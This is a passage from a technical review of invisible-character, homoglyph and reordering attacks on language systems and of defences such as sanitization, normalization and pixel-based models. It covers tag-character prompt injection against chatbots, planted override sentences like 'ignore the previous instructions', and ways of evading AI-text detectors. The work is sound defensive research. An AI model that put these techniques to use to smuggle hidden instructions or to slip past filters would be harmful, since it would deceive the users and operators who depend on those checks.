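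Zero-width characters probably make text look machine-written because the attack inserts so many of them. A language model soon predicts the repeated character easily, which raises the text's average predictability. An ordinary document might contain a few stray zero-width characters, but the experiment doesn't show how those would affect detection. The experiment also used English texts from 2024, and the percentages could change with newer generators.

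### Hiding a writer's style

A person may want to disguise their writing style for good reasons, such as to post anonymously about an employer. Dilworth tested this kind of disguise with a published program for the "imposters" method, which checks whether a disputed text is closer to a candidate's writing than to that of other authors. A score above 0.5 counts as a match, but scores between about 0.39 and 0.63 are uncertain.

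He put one homoglyph into one word of the test sentence, then one into each of two words, and so on up to all eight. Altering one or two words did not hide the author, although altering two well-chosen words would defeat a comparison of three-word sequences. Altering three words, or 37.5 percent of the sentence, hid the author, and altering more than four added little. Replacing vowels worked as well as replacing consonants.

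Dilworth infers that a text of 101 words would need about 38 altered ones. A single eight-word sentence is weak evidence for this, because each altered word raises the altered share by 12.5 percentage points and the sentence contains little style to measure. In a longer text, altering "the" and "of" would presumably do more than altering rare words, because methods such as Burrows's Delta rely on common words. The alterations also don't change sentence length, punctuation or favourite expressions, which a human expert can still see. An investigator who restores the ordinary letters gets the original word counts back.

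### Do the edits give the writer away?

A cheat who uses Unicode edits to evade a detector arguably leaves proof of intent, because honest essays rarely contain them. Creanga and Dinu note that homoglyphs are easy to detect by checking the characters.

Shill and Nandi give a rough measure of how often tables of look-alikes change unaltered text. They applied two tables to 2,160 unaltered documents, two thirds of them written by people. A table of 47 common look-alikes changed something in 2.8 percent of the documents, and Unicode's much longer list changed something in 15.3 percent. In a second collection, the shares were 0.8 and 2.0 percent.

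Even a false-positive rate of 2.8 percent is too high for a rule that treats any listed character as proof. If 100 of 10,000 essays were disguised and the rule caught them all, it would also flag about 277 of the 9,900 honest ones, so nearly three quarters of the flagged essays would be honest.

Some innocent matches occur because the short table includes the Greek letters α, ν and ρ, which science students use as symbols. Oxford Brookes University's *What are Turnitin flags in Feedback Studio* illustrates the replaced-character flag with the similar-looking Latin p and Greek ρ, but a physics student may use ρ for density throughout an assignment.

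Multilingual writers can have other innocent reasons for mixing scripts. A Russian quotation contains whole Cyrillic words, which will pass a check for mixed scripts within a word. Typing mistakes can also mix scripts within a word. The Cyrillic с is on the same key as the Latin c on the standard Russian keyboard layout, so someone who switches layouts a moment too late can type a perfect homoglyph. Most other keys produce a visibly wrong letter, which the writer would correct, so such accidents explain one or two stray letters but not a Cyrillic а in every other word. This distinction matters because these writers already face more false accusations. Shill and Nandi cite a 2023 study in which AI-text detectors flagged over 60 percent of English essays by non-native speakers.

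Text copied from a PDF can contain soft hyphens, unusual spaces and joined letters such as ﬁ, which is a single character. A PDF with a faulty character map can produce wrong letters throughout a quotation, as a doctored PDF would. But PDFs lost most of the invisible characters that Li and colleagues put into them, so copying from a PDF is a poor explanation for hundreds of zero-width spaces.

Universities that use Turnitin's flags warn staff about false alarms. The University of Reading's *Turnitin* page lists unconventional formatting and students' own fonts as possible causes, and Oxford Brookes University found that its own tests produced false hidden-text flags. Turnitin writes that a flag "is not necessarily an indicator of a problem".

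The number and position of the characters are much better evidence of deliberate evasion than their presence. To break every three-word sequence in a copied essay of 1,000 words, a student has to alter about 333 words, which neither typing mistakes nor copying from a PDF would do. This evidence is weaker for AI-text detectors, because two to six edits defeated some of them, and so few could be accidental. It is also missing when cheats use only ordinary characters. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, the detector Binoculars caught 30 percent of the machine texts instead of 74 percent, and a search for unusual characters would have found nothing.

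Looking suspicious may not matter to an anonymous author, because concealing one's name is usually no offence. The greater risk is having two accounts linked. Hardly anyone else uses such character substitutions, so if the same ones appear in posts from both accounts, they could connect the accounts more reliably than the writing style they were meant to hide.

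## Cleaning the input and what it cannot remove

Many of these attacks fail if a program cleans the text before anything else processes it. In 2021 Boucher and colleagues concluded that language systems need careful input sanitization, just as conventional software does. The case for it rests on three claims:

1. Harmful edits use characters that a program can identify.
2. The program can remove or replace those characters without losing anything.
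3. The text that remains is the text the reader sees.

If all three were true, a model would always receive the text the reader sees, and an imperceptible edit would have no effect. But each is true of only some edits.

### Which characters are harmful?

A program can easily find the tag version of a space in the middle of "funding", but most characters in these attacks are harmful only in the wrong place. The Cyrillic а is an ordinary letter in a Russian word, and the capital I that replaces the lowercase l in "paypaI" is an ordinary English letter.

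Lists of suspicious characters are also incomplete. Li and colleagues' list, for example, leaves out variation selectors. The lists need regular updates too, since the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* added 13,047 characters and four scripts. Official advice also goes out of date. The Consortium's *Stabilized Technical Report* warns that nobody has maintained its older security guide, UTR #36, since 2014, and that some of the guide's recommendations may mislead.

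A developer can instead allow only listed characters, which blocks unfamiliar invisible characters by default. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) proposes strict lists of permitted spaces and control characters, with separate rules for each script so that multilingual text still passes.

### What normalization changes

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms, all of which split characters into their parts and sort any accents into a fixed order. The two forms with a C in their names then recombine letters and accents. The two with a K also replace compatibility equivalents, such as full-width letters, with plain characters.

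| Stored text | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as one character | e + accent | é | e + accent | é |
| Full-width ａ | ａ | ａ | a | a |
| 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 | 25 |
| Cyrillic а | а | а | а | а |
| Zero-width space | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

No Unicode normalization form replaces a Cyrillic look-alike with its Latin counterpart or removes a zero-width space, so normalization alone stops few of these attacks. The K forms (NFKC and NFKD) also lose information. They turn "2⁵ = 32" into "25 = 32", and 1¼ into 11⁄4. The Unicode Consortium says they must not be "blindly applied to arbitrary text". The K forms suit usernames, or a temporary copy that a program uses only for matching.

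### Removing invisible characters

Deleting every invisible character repairs "funding" but damages other text:

| Original | After deletion |
|---|---|
| "funding" with a tag character inside | "funding" |
| Persian for "a letter" | Persian for "names of" |
| "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala | The same name with "Sri" in an unacceptable form |
| Rainbow flag emoji | A white flag and a rainbow |
| Flag of Wales emoji | A plain black flag |

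The two Persian expressions contain the same six letters in the same order and differ only by a zero-width non-joiner. A translation system that deletes this character has to infer the intended meaning from the rest of the sentence.

A program can reduce the damage by checking the characters next to each joiner. The Unicode Consortium's rules for identifiers permit a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect and, in certain Indic sequences, either joiner after a virama, the sign that removes a consonant's vowel. A non-joiner inside "funding" fails the test because Latin letters don't connect in this way. The check takes little computing time, since joiners are rare.

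These rules don't cover emojis, so ordinary messages need another rule. Tamil uses a joiner in only one specific case, but the rules also permit it in other Tamil sequences. Most of those look the same with or without the joiner, so an attacker could still hide one there.

Graves recommends removing tag characters and suspicious zero-width sequences before text reaches a language model. Because some emojis use these characters, he advises filtering for the patterns that hidden messages use instead of deleting whole categories of character. This makes sense for hidden messages, which need long runs of invisible characters, but the filter could miss the single invisible character that splits "funding".

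### Restoring the displayed order

Deleting a control character isn't enough if it changed what the reader saw. In the payment example, deleting the override would leave the model with 4321 instead of the displayed 1234. Boucher recommends that the program work out the displayed order, rewrite the digits in that order, and then delete the override.

After working out how the text is displayed, the program must put Hebrew and Arabic words back into reading order. If it copied the display from left to right, the stored word CAR (with capitals standing for Hebrew letters) would become RAC. Most Hebrew and Arabic text contains no reordering controls, so the program can leave it unchanged. This approach is much less disruptive than rejecting all text in these scripts, or all text that contains a control.

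Boucher also suggests deleting the controls from the displayed text, so that the user sees 4321 as well. This works only in programs that show the text to the user.

Backspace characters are harder to clean because a terminal hides the extra letter before the backspace, while a browser shows it. Carrying out the backspace gives the model the text a terminal user sees, and removing only the backspace character gives it the text a browser user sees, so no cleaning rule can match both. Boucher doubts that many applications need deletion controls, so a warning may be the better choice.

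### Mapping look-alikes

*All You Need is "Leet"* (2025), a study of how to evade hate-speech detectors, suggests reversing the attacker's table of substitutes and calls this trivial because the researchers already have the table. Boucher, who considers the whole of Unicode, calls the same task daunting. Both are right about their own case, but a real defender doesn't have the attacker's table.

A table that always maps look-alikes to Latin letters also corrupts legitimate text in other alphabets. It turns the Russian word сахар into "caxap" and a physicist's ρ into p, a common symbol for pressure.

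Boucher's alternative relies on the fact that people often mix languages in a sentence but seldom mix scripts in a word. The program finds words with letters from more than one script and converts the other letters to the script that dominates. If two of the six letters in "pаypаl" are Cyrillic, Latin dominates and the program restores the word. But if an attacker replaces all five letters that have a Cyrillic look-alike, Cyrillic dominates, and the program may convert the remaining l to Cyrillic too. The rule also misses all-Cyrillic words and "paypaI", which ends in a capital i, because each uses only one script.

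Shill and Nandi tested cleaning on the AI-text detectors described earlier. They deleted zero-width characters, replaced the 47 look-alikes in their table and converted the text to NFKC. This restored, byte for byte, 97 percent of the documents that contained zero-width characters. The log-likelihood detector flagged 98.5 percent of the altered human texts before cleaning and 1.0 percent after.

For homoglyphs, cleaning restored detection to between 86 and 104 percent of its normal rate across detectors. Unicode's full table removed 98.0 percent of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8 percent for the short table, but didn't improve detection overall. It also made four of the nine detectors flag more unaltered human texts, while the short table did this to none of them. One reason is that the full table maps some forms of capital I to a small l. However, the short table covers the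 characters the attack used in the test, so the result doesn't show how it would perform against other substitutes.

### Rejecting or flagging the text

A system can also refuse suspicious input or pass it to a person. Boucher thinks stopping and raising an alarm is often the best response to a word that mixes scripts. Silently discarding the word is dangerous because it can change the meaning of the text. If an attacker writes "Do not pay" with a Cyrillic о in "not", a program that discards mixed-script words will output "Do pay".

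Repair also destroys evidence. In the loan emails of 2026, the tag character was a much better sign of a scam than the word it split. To preserve such evidence, *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original with the cleaned text, recording what the program removed, and requiring approval when risky characters appear near code or database queries. A system can then use the cleaned text and still treat the repair as a warning.

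The table compares the tools. "Stripping" here means deleting both invisible and control characters.

| Edit | NFKC | Stripping | Resolving order | Look-alike table | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | Repairs | No effect | No effect | Repairs if listed | Possible |
| Cyrillic а in "paypal" | No effect | No effect | No effect | Repairs | Possible: mixed scripts |
| Capital I in "paypaI" | No effect | No effect | No effect | Unsafe: also changes genuine I's | Difficult |
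| Zero-width space or tag character | No effect | Repairs | No effect | No effect | Possible |
| Override with reversed digits | No effect | Leaves digits reversed | Repairs | No effect | Possible |
| Surplus letter and backspace | No effect | Leaves the letter | No effect: needs its own step | No effect | Possible |
| *Main cost to honest writers* | Lost superscripts and fractions | Damaged Persian, Sinhala and emojis | Small if done carefully | Corrupted Russian and Greek | Blocked messages |

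### The order of the steps

Normalizing text after a security check can make the check useless. Suppose a website blocks comments that contain `<script>`, which can make a browser run code. An attacker replaces the `<` with its full-width version, ＜, and the filter finds no match. If the site then converts the comment to NFKC before publishing it, the ＜ becomes an ordinary `<` and the browser may run the code. UnicodeFYI's *Normalization Attack* advises normalizing input as soon as it arrives, before any security check. Microsoft likewise advises normalizing text before an email filter matches it.

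The cleaning steps also depend on one another. A workable order is:

1. Work out the displayed order and carry out any backspaces, while the controls are still there.
2. Delete invisible characters that have no legitimate purpose in their context.
3. Normalize the text.
4. Map look-alikes where the context allows it.
5. Normalize again, then run the security checks.

Mapping has to come after the display order because it can change a character's direction. In the Unicode Consortium's table, for instance, the digit 1 becomes the letter l, and the renderer orders digits and letters differently. (The Consortium uses the same sequence for skeletons.)

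The final normalization is needed because joining two normalized strings can produce a string that isn't normalized. If the first ends in "a" and the second starts with a combining circumflex, the joined string contains a pair that NFC would replace with the single character "â". A program that normalizes each field of a form and then joins the fields can therefore produce unnormalized text.

### Cleaning both sides of a comparison

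A search engine finds a page only if the query and the page match after cleaning. Cleaning just one of them leaves part of the attack intact:

| Search engine cleans | Ordinary query finds altered page | Pasted altered query finds altered page |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes |
| Queries only | No | No |
| Pages only | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes, alongside ordinary pages |

When a search engine cleans both queries and pages, it treats altered and ordinary spellings as the same search. If it cleans only queries, a company can still hide an embarrassing filing, and if it cleans only pages, someone who pastes an altered drug name may find nothing. After changing its cleaning rules, the engine has to process its stored pages again.

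Input to machine-learning models needs the same consistency between training and use. If a developer trains a model on Persian text that contains non-joiners and then deletes them from users' messages, the model receives forms that were rare in its training data. A mismatch also occurs when the training text was clean and the users' text is not.

*Unvalidated Trust* also recommends that a safety filter and the model it protects treat Unicode in the same way. If the filter deletes tag characters only from its own copy of a message, it finds nothing wrong, and the model still receives the original with the hidden instruction in it. The model should receive the cleaned copy instead.

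*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* found that cleaning the Unicode and HTML of web pages made language models less likely to follow planted instructions. It acknowledges that cleaning may cause a search to miss relevant passages.

### The Antares-Smaug study

Most tests of cleaning use the attack that the cleaner was designed for. Khan and P (2026), researchers at Intel, took more care in *Antares-Smaug* to separate the attack from the cleaner's design. Their November 2026 study tested Laya, an open model that chooses from a list of options. Laya receives a text, a question and the options with short descriptions, and gives each option a probability. It produces no text, and software may act on its choice without anyone checking.

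The researchers used 566 short texts written by a language model, such as a customer's comment to label as positive, negative or neutral. They applied 81 kinds of edit. Most added sentences, such as an order to choose a particular option, and 16 of them changed characters. They called their main version of Laya fine-tune v1, and it answered 87.1 percent of the unaltered items correctly. The table shows the share of those right answers that it lost under a selection of character edits:

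| Edit | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72% |
| Full-width letters | 71% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes wherever available | 57% |
| Variation selectors after 30% of characters | 54% |
| Soft hyphens at a 30% rate | 41.0% |
| Zero-width spaces after 30% of characters | 36.5% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 30% of letters | 19.7% |
| Combining accents | 12.4% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 10% of letters | 5.7% |
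| Hidden message in tag characters | 2.8% |
| Right-to-left override | 2.6% |

Losses closely tracked the growth in the number of tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the 16 edits (1 would mean identical rankings). This fits the tokenizer explanation. Homoglyphs did less damage than invisible characters at the same rate, although Khan and P had predicted they would do more. Some of the heaviest edits may also have pushed text out of the model's 512-token window.

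The override result doesn't mean that reordering is harmless. Khan and P list this edit among those that leave the tokens alone, so the letters apparently stayed in their normal stored order. The model read ordinary text, while a person would have seen it reversed. In Boucher's attack, by contrast, the attacker rearranges the stored letters. Full-width letters and added accents are plainly visible, although Khan and P write that readers can't see any of the character edits.

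#### What the sanitizers missed

Khan and P wrote their first sanitizer using only some of the attack families and froze the code before seeing any results from the others. It deleted zero-width spaces, replaced Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words and removed sentences with suspicious phrases such as "ignore the previous instructions". They wrote a second, broader sanitizer with all the families in mind. It converted text to NFKC, deleted all control and format characters and variation selectors, and also replaced Greek look-alikes.

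| Attack on fine-tune v1 | No cleaning | Frozen sanitizer | Informed sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted sentences, families used in the design | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Planted sentences, unseen families | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Unicode edits, unseen family | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Floods of extra text, unseen families | 21.6% | 21.4% | 26.6% |

The figures for planted sentences show how often the model chose the attacker's option. The figures for Unicode edits show how many right answers the model lost, and the figures for floods combine both measures.

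The frozen sanitizer had no rules for soft hyphens, variation selectors, full-width letters or Greek look-alikes, so about two thirds of the Unicode damage remained. The informed sanitizer removed nearly all of it, so ordinary rules were good enough when their writers had anticipated the characters. Khan and P treat its 1.5 percent result as an upper bound on what such rules can do, rather than a measure of how they handle unseen attacks.

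Neither sanitizer lowered this model's accuracy on unaltered text. This is weak evidence about their effect on non-English text, because only 120 of the 566 items were in other languages.

An attacker who can try several versions succeeds much more often. With the frozen sanitizer in place, an average planted sentence or similar trick succeeded 18.3 percent of the time. When Khan and P picked the best of 34 such tricks for each item, success rose to 84.2 percent. This experiment left out pure character edits, but a spammer could search in the same way for an invisible character that a filter doesn't delete.

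They also tried to flag attacks by deleting the option names from the text and measuring how far the answer moved. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this scored 0.95 for unseen sentence attacks but only 0.46 for Unicode edits and neutral floods. Measures based on the model's confidence scored about 0.84 on Unicode edits and neutral floods. With thresholds set for a 5 percent false alarm rate on familiar data, the checks had a rate of 8 to 18 percent on new kinds of text.

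The study used one small model, invented texts and attacks the researchers wrote themselves, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real messages or to large chatbots. The contrast between the two sanitizers is more likely to carry over.

### Training on altered text

Developers can also train a model to cope with edits that cleaning misses. The defences in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), an early study of look-alike characters, included training on altered text and rules that restore the original letters. Khan and P report that the study found this training did not always help against attacks missing from the training data.

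Their own results were worse. They retrained Laya on its usual data plus 761 extra examples and compared it with a version whose 761 extra examples were unaltered.

| Extra training examples | Change in losses from unseen Unicode edits |
|---|---|
| Character edits only | −3.7 points |
| Planted sentences, character edits and irrelevant text | −3.0 points |

Losses in the comparison version were about 35 percent, so most of the problem remained after training. The same mixed training cut the success rate of planted sentences not seen in training from 33.4 to 3.4 percent. A model can apparently learn to ignore a sentence that names an option, whatever its wording, but learning about one invisible character helps little with another.

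Salman and colleagues got much better results when they retrained their spam filter, even against homoglyphs missing from its training data. The studies differ in task, amount of altered text and edits used, so they don't contradict each other. Spam may also be easier to recognize from the few words that remain intact.

Combining mixed training with the informed sanitizer worked best. Laya then lost 9.1 percent of its right answers to character edits and floods of irrelevant text, compared with 23.0 percent for fine-tune v1. Training can compensate for some gaps in the sanitizer's rules, but deleting a zero-width space is easier and more reliable than training a model to ignore it.

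### What AI providers do

Most public evidence about commercial chatbots concerns tag characters and comes from outside tests. In 2025 the security company FireTail tested several assistants with tag characters. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, but Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not.

Resistance to hidden instructions doesn't prove that a provider deletes the characters. In Graves's tests, Claude models could decode tag characters when they had hints and a tool, so the characters must have reached them. FireTail's result could be due to cleaning in the chat product or to training against hidden instructions. The products have also changed since then.

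AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, written for developers who build on large language models, explains how attackers can use the Tags block for prompt injection and what the block's legitimate uses are.

Google declined to change Gemini. According to Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini*, the company regarded the attack as social engineering (tricking a person) rather than a security fault. That description fits someone pasting a stranger's text into a chatbot better than it fits Gemini reading email and calendar invitations in Google Workspace, where hidden text could change an event's description or apparent organizer. The OECD's AI incident register entry *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) lists identity spoofing and data breaches among the risks. Deleting tag characters outside valid flag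 emojis would block this attack with almost no effect on legitimate users, but an attacker could still hide instructions in other ways, such as white text on a white page.

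## Models that read text as an image

A cleaning rule works only on the characters its writer thought to list. A model that reads text as an image doesn't need a list, because it should receive what a human reader sees.

A zero-width space normally leaves the image unchanged, so a model that uses only the image treats the original and altered text the same way. A Cyrillic look-alike may change a few pixels, in which case the output depends on how the model handles small differences.

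### Three designs

| Design | What the model receives | Effect of a Cyrillic а in "paypal" |
|---|---|---|
| Optical character recognition (OCR) | Ordinary text that a recognition program has read from the picture | Usually disappears |
| Glyph embeddings | One list of numbers for each stored character, taken from its shape | One list changes slightly |
| Pixel model | The picture itself, cut into strips or squares | A few pixels change |

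Glyph embeddings protect against fewer edits than the other designs because the program draws each character separately, in stored order. They can represent the Cyrillic а and the Latin a similarly, but digits stored in reverse order stay reversed, and an invisible character still takes up a position in the input.

### Reading the text back with OCR

Boucher doubts that better tokenizers could solve the problem. Even if a developer added every invisible character to the vocabulary, the altered text would still differ from the training data, and the model would still receive reordered letters in the wrong order. OCR deals with both problems, and a developer can put it in front of an existing model without retraining. Microsoft's filters ran a similar check on the loan emails of 2026.

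Boucher tested the idea on the Fairseq translation model, using 500 altered sentences for each of the four kinds of edit. A script executed the control characters and rendered each sentence as an image in GNU Unifont. It then read the image with Tesseract, an open-source OCR program, and passed the resulting text to the translation model.

Rendering the text as an image and reading it back with the optical character recognition program Tesseract stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the BLEU score on unaltered sentences by 6.2 percent, because Tesseract sometimes misread them. Tesseract misread homoglyphs more often than ordinary letters, so the method protected less well as the number of substitutions grew.

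The test favoured the defence. Boucher had tuned Tesseract to Unifont, the font in the pictures. The altered sentences came from attacks on the unprotected translator, so nobody had searched for edits that would fool Tesseract. Much of the success against reordering and deletion also came from the opening script, which undid those edits before the program drew any picture.

### A picture for every character

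Eger, Şahin and colleagues tested glyph embeddings in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*. They drew each of the first 30,000 Unicode characters as a 24 × 24 grid of brightness values and joined the rows into a list of 576 numbers. Characters that look alike therefore have similar lists. An ordinary language model has to learn each character's numbers from the texts in which it appears. In the comparison model, which used this method, the nearest neighbours of the letter i included several unrelated Chinese characters.

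To test the design, they built an attack called VIPER, for "visual perturber". With probability p, it replaces each character in a text with one of up to 20 similar ones. An easier version always adds the same accent to a given letter, so that c becomes ĉ. Most of these edits are visible, so VIPER tests whether a machine can read altered text that a person can still read. It is less informative about edits that a person would miss.

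People read the altered text very well. Six university staff and students tried to restore the original sentences, and they got 75 percent of those with the easy accents exactly right. They got 72.5 percent of the unaltered sentences exactly right, as they made copying mistakes there too. Even when VIPER had altered 80 percent of the characters, they restored at least 93 percent correctly.

The language models did much worse. The table gives their scores relative to their scores on clean text:

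| Task | Characters altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Turning spelling into pronunciation | 10% | 40% |
| Labelling nouns, verbs and so on | 40% | More than 40% |
| Detecting toxic comments | 90% | 30% |

The toxicity detector was less robust than its 30 percent drop in score suggests. The score measures how well the detector ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, and random ranking scores 0.5 out of 1. If the detector started near 1, a 30 percent drop took it more than halfway to random ranking.

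Glyph embeddings alone were a disappointing defence. They helped considerably with pronunciation but slightly worsened word labelling. Training on altered text worked better, and combining the two worked better still. With half the characters altered, training alone raised the word-labelling score by about 12 percentage points, and the combination by about 20.

Eger and colleagues suspect that the later layers of their model, which combine characters into words, weakened the visual information. The embeddings were also crude because they compared pictures position by position, so a small and a large version of the same letter could seem unrelated.

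A simple rule that replaced every unusual character with the most similar plain one almost completely undid the easy accents. It worked less well on more varied substitutes, and it corrupted some genuine foreign words, as a table of look-alikes also does.

### Feeding the picture to the model

A pixel model sees neighbouring letters together and never has to decide which character a shape represents. Salesky, Etter and Post (2021), in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, built a translation model this way:

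1. The program draws the whole sentence as one grey-scale strip.
2. It moves a window along the strip and cuts out overlapping slices. If the strip is 600 pixels wide, the window is 20 pixels wide and each step is 10 pixels, this gives (600 − 20) / 10 + 1 = 59 slices.
3. A small image-processing network turns each slice into a list of numbers.
4. An ordinary translation model uses those lists in place of token embeddings and writes the translation in subword tokens.

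In one translation test, a program replaced Cyrillic letters in Russian sentences with Latin look-alikes. The pixel model's translations barely got worse, even when the program replaced every letter that had a look-alike. The subword model's BLEU score fell towards zero. A model that read single characters did no better, scoring only 0.2 when half the words contained substitutes. In one example, the pixel model correctly produced "I'm going to tell you about this technology", while the subword model wrote about putting "my mouth in the dam".

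The advantage was smaller on errors that occur naturally. In a set of Russian patents, about 3 percent of the characters were not Cyrillic. Some were OCR errors and others were correct, as in chemical formulas. The pixel model scored 10.5 BLEU on these patents and the subword model 9.9. Both had been trained on transcripts of talks, so the unfamiliar subject probably lowered both scores more than the wrong letters did.

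#### PIXEL

*Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) introduced PIXEL, a general-purpose model that draws text on a strip 16 pixels high and 8,464 pixels wide, then cuts the strip into 529 squares. During training, the model learns to redraw a hidden quarter of the squares from the rest, much as BERT learns to fill in missing words. Developers then replace the part that redraws the squares with one suited to their task.

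PIXEL trained on roughly the same English text as BERT, which makes the comparison fairly clean:

| Test | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling English words | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| The same, with heavy use of look-alikes | 38% | above 92% |
| Labelling Coptic words | 26.5% | 96.0% |
| Set of English comprehension tasks | 80.0 | 74.1 |
| Finding answers in an English text | 88.2 | 81.4 |

The look-alikes came from the Unicode Consortium's confusables data. The Coptic and look-alike results have the same explanation. BERT's tokenizer turned almost 94 percent of the Coptic tokens into the unknown token, while PIXEL received the characters' shapes.

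Rust and colleagues included look-alikes both in the examples they used to adapt the two models to the task and in the test. The result therefore shows that PIXEL can learn to read altered text, but not that it can read such text without training on it. BERT still failed after the same training, presumably because the unknown token gave it nothing to learn from. In their tests, PIXEL also struggled with text in a font it had not been trained on.

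### Pixel models in 2025 and 2026

PIXEL could classify text but not write it. *PIXAR* (2024) introduced a version that writes by drawing the next squares of the image. This version scored close to GPT-2 on two reading tests and handled altered letters better, but it performed worse than more advanced token models. One difficulty is that a fixed square may contain the end of one word and the start of the next. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) avoids this by giving each word its own visual embedding, which makes predicting the next word practical.

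*MIXAR* (2026) extends PIXAR to several languages and scripts. In its look-alike test, each letter in the English prompts had a 10 percent chance of being replaced, using only characters that look like the original letters in the model's fonts. The MIXAR models kept between 54 and 83 percent of their clean accuracy, compared with between 26 and 56 percent for the token models.

This is a clear advantage, but the MIXAR models still lost 17 to 46 percent of their accuracy to edits that barely changed the picture.

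Speech software shows a similar pattern. *Pixel-TTS* (2026) compared two programs that read text aloud, one taking the text as characters and the other as images. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the text, so it can exceed 100%.

| Share of eligible letters replaced by homoglyphs | Errors, character input | Errors, picture input |
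|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.7% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 119.6% | 34.9% |

*Pixel-KWS* (2026) applies the idea to finding a typed keyword in a recording. Its tests altered only the keyword, so any change in accuracy came from the text. These systems are specialized, and pixel language models remain small. MIXAR's 477-million-parameter version is much smaller than the models behind current chatbots.

#### Storing long documents as pictures

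Developers have since had a reason unrelated to security to give models text as images, which is that it can save computation. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that reads text from compressed images. In tests on 100 English pages, each with 600 to 1,300 text tokens, accuracy began to decline when each image token represented more than about ten text tokens. At that ratio, a page of 1,000 text tokens takes about 100 image tokens. The paper suggests that complicated layouts and blurred letters cause the errors at higher ratios.

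In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much DeepSeek's model was reading the text and how much it was guessing. When they corrupted words and sentences so that the model could not predict the text from its meaning, its performance fell from about 90 to 20 percent. Older OCR systems, which work in separate stages, were affected much less. DeepSeek's model also failed completely at around 10,000 text tokens.

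Context may help a model read an ordinary word with one odd letter, but it does not help with the digits of an account number, which Boucher's reordering attack alters. Converting "Send money to account 1234" to a compressed image could therefore remove a hidden override but still cause the model to misread a digit. Neither paper tested Unicode edits, so this is a guess.

### Marks that people read past

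In *When Vision Fails* (2023), Boucher, Blessing and colleagues attacked the visual defences by adding combining marks, such as accents, to letters, which visibly changes the image the model reads. An attacker who can submit only text cannot control individual pixels, but can choose marks that add a few pixels where the model is easily confused.

The attack used the same search as the 2021 attacks, with up to five marks per sentence. For each candidate, the program drew the sentence in Arial Unicode and ran the model, then kept the marks that worsened the model's output most. In the table, TrOCR is Microsoft's OCR model, and chrF is a translation score from 0 to 100 that compares short sequences of characters.

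| System | Measure | No marks | Up to five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR alone | Average character errors | 0 | 12 |
| TrOCR, then Fairseq translation | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| TrOCR, then IBM toxicity detection | Correct answers | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| Salesky and colleagues' pixel translator | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| CANINE question answering | F1 score | 67.6 | 5.0 |

Two marks were enough to make the protected toxicity detector perform worse than guessing. The figure for TrOCR alone slightly overstates its mistakes, because the search compared its output with the marked text. A program that read every letter correctly but ignored all five marks would be counted as making five errors. The last row covers a different defence, since CANINE takes code points as input rather than an image.

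The fourth row and Salesky and colleagues' result seem to conflict because they come from different kinds of test. Salesky and colleagues used a standard language tool to add correct vowel marks to Arabic, and their own model lost at most 4 BLEU points. Boucher and Blessing's program put arbitrary marks wherever they hurt the model most, and a model that handles ordinary variation can still fail under that kind of search.

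#### Can people still read the text?

Boucher and colleagues recruited 200 online workers in the United States and excluded six for careless answers. The remaining 194 were shown marked sentences and asked to retype them without the marks, and 93.3 to 97.9 percent retyped each one correctly. They also judged whether 12 marked sentences were toxic. On the six that the protected model had misjudged, 93.8 to 99.0 percent of people answered correctly.

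This is good evidence that the sentences remained readable, but not that people overlooked the marks, because nobody asked them about that. The survey also contained no unmarked versions, so it can't show whether the marks made reading slower or harder. "Yjur house is üg̃ly, too" is plainly odd, so the attack doesn't meet the definition of an imperceptible edit, as the paper acknowledges. That hardly matters to someone trying to get an insult past a moderation model.

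The paper also describes how a company that has to hand printed documents to its opponent in a lawsuit could add small marks to the text. Lawyers could read every page, but a search of the scanned documents would miss the altered words.

#### Removing the marks

The proposed defence is to delete the characters from U+0300 to U+036F before drawing the text. The paper says this "fully mitigates" the attack, which is right for the marks it tested, since they all lie in this range. But the range contains 112 characters, and the paper counts 256 combining marks in Unicode, so an attacker could try marks outside it, if the defender's font can draw them.

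Deletion would also let texts that look identical give the model different inputs, the problem that rendering text as an image was meant to solve. An é stored as one character keeps its accent, while an é stored as e plus a combining accent loses it. Normalizing to NFC first would turn both into the single character and leave only the unusual combinations to delete. Attackers could still use accented letters that exist as single characters, such as the ĉ in VIPER's easy version.

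A developer who needs the accents can train the model on marked text instead. Boucher and colleagues warn that such a model may learn to read text that people can no longer read, which would create another mismatch between the model and people.

### Changing the pixels directly

An attacker who supplies an image instead of text has far more freedom. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) studied small changes to images of text that make OCR programs misread whole words. Simply pasting in altered letters did not work, because these programs read a line at a time.

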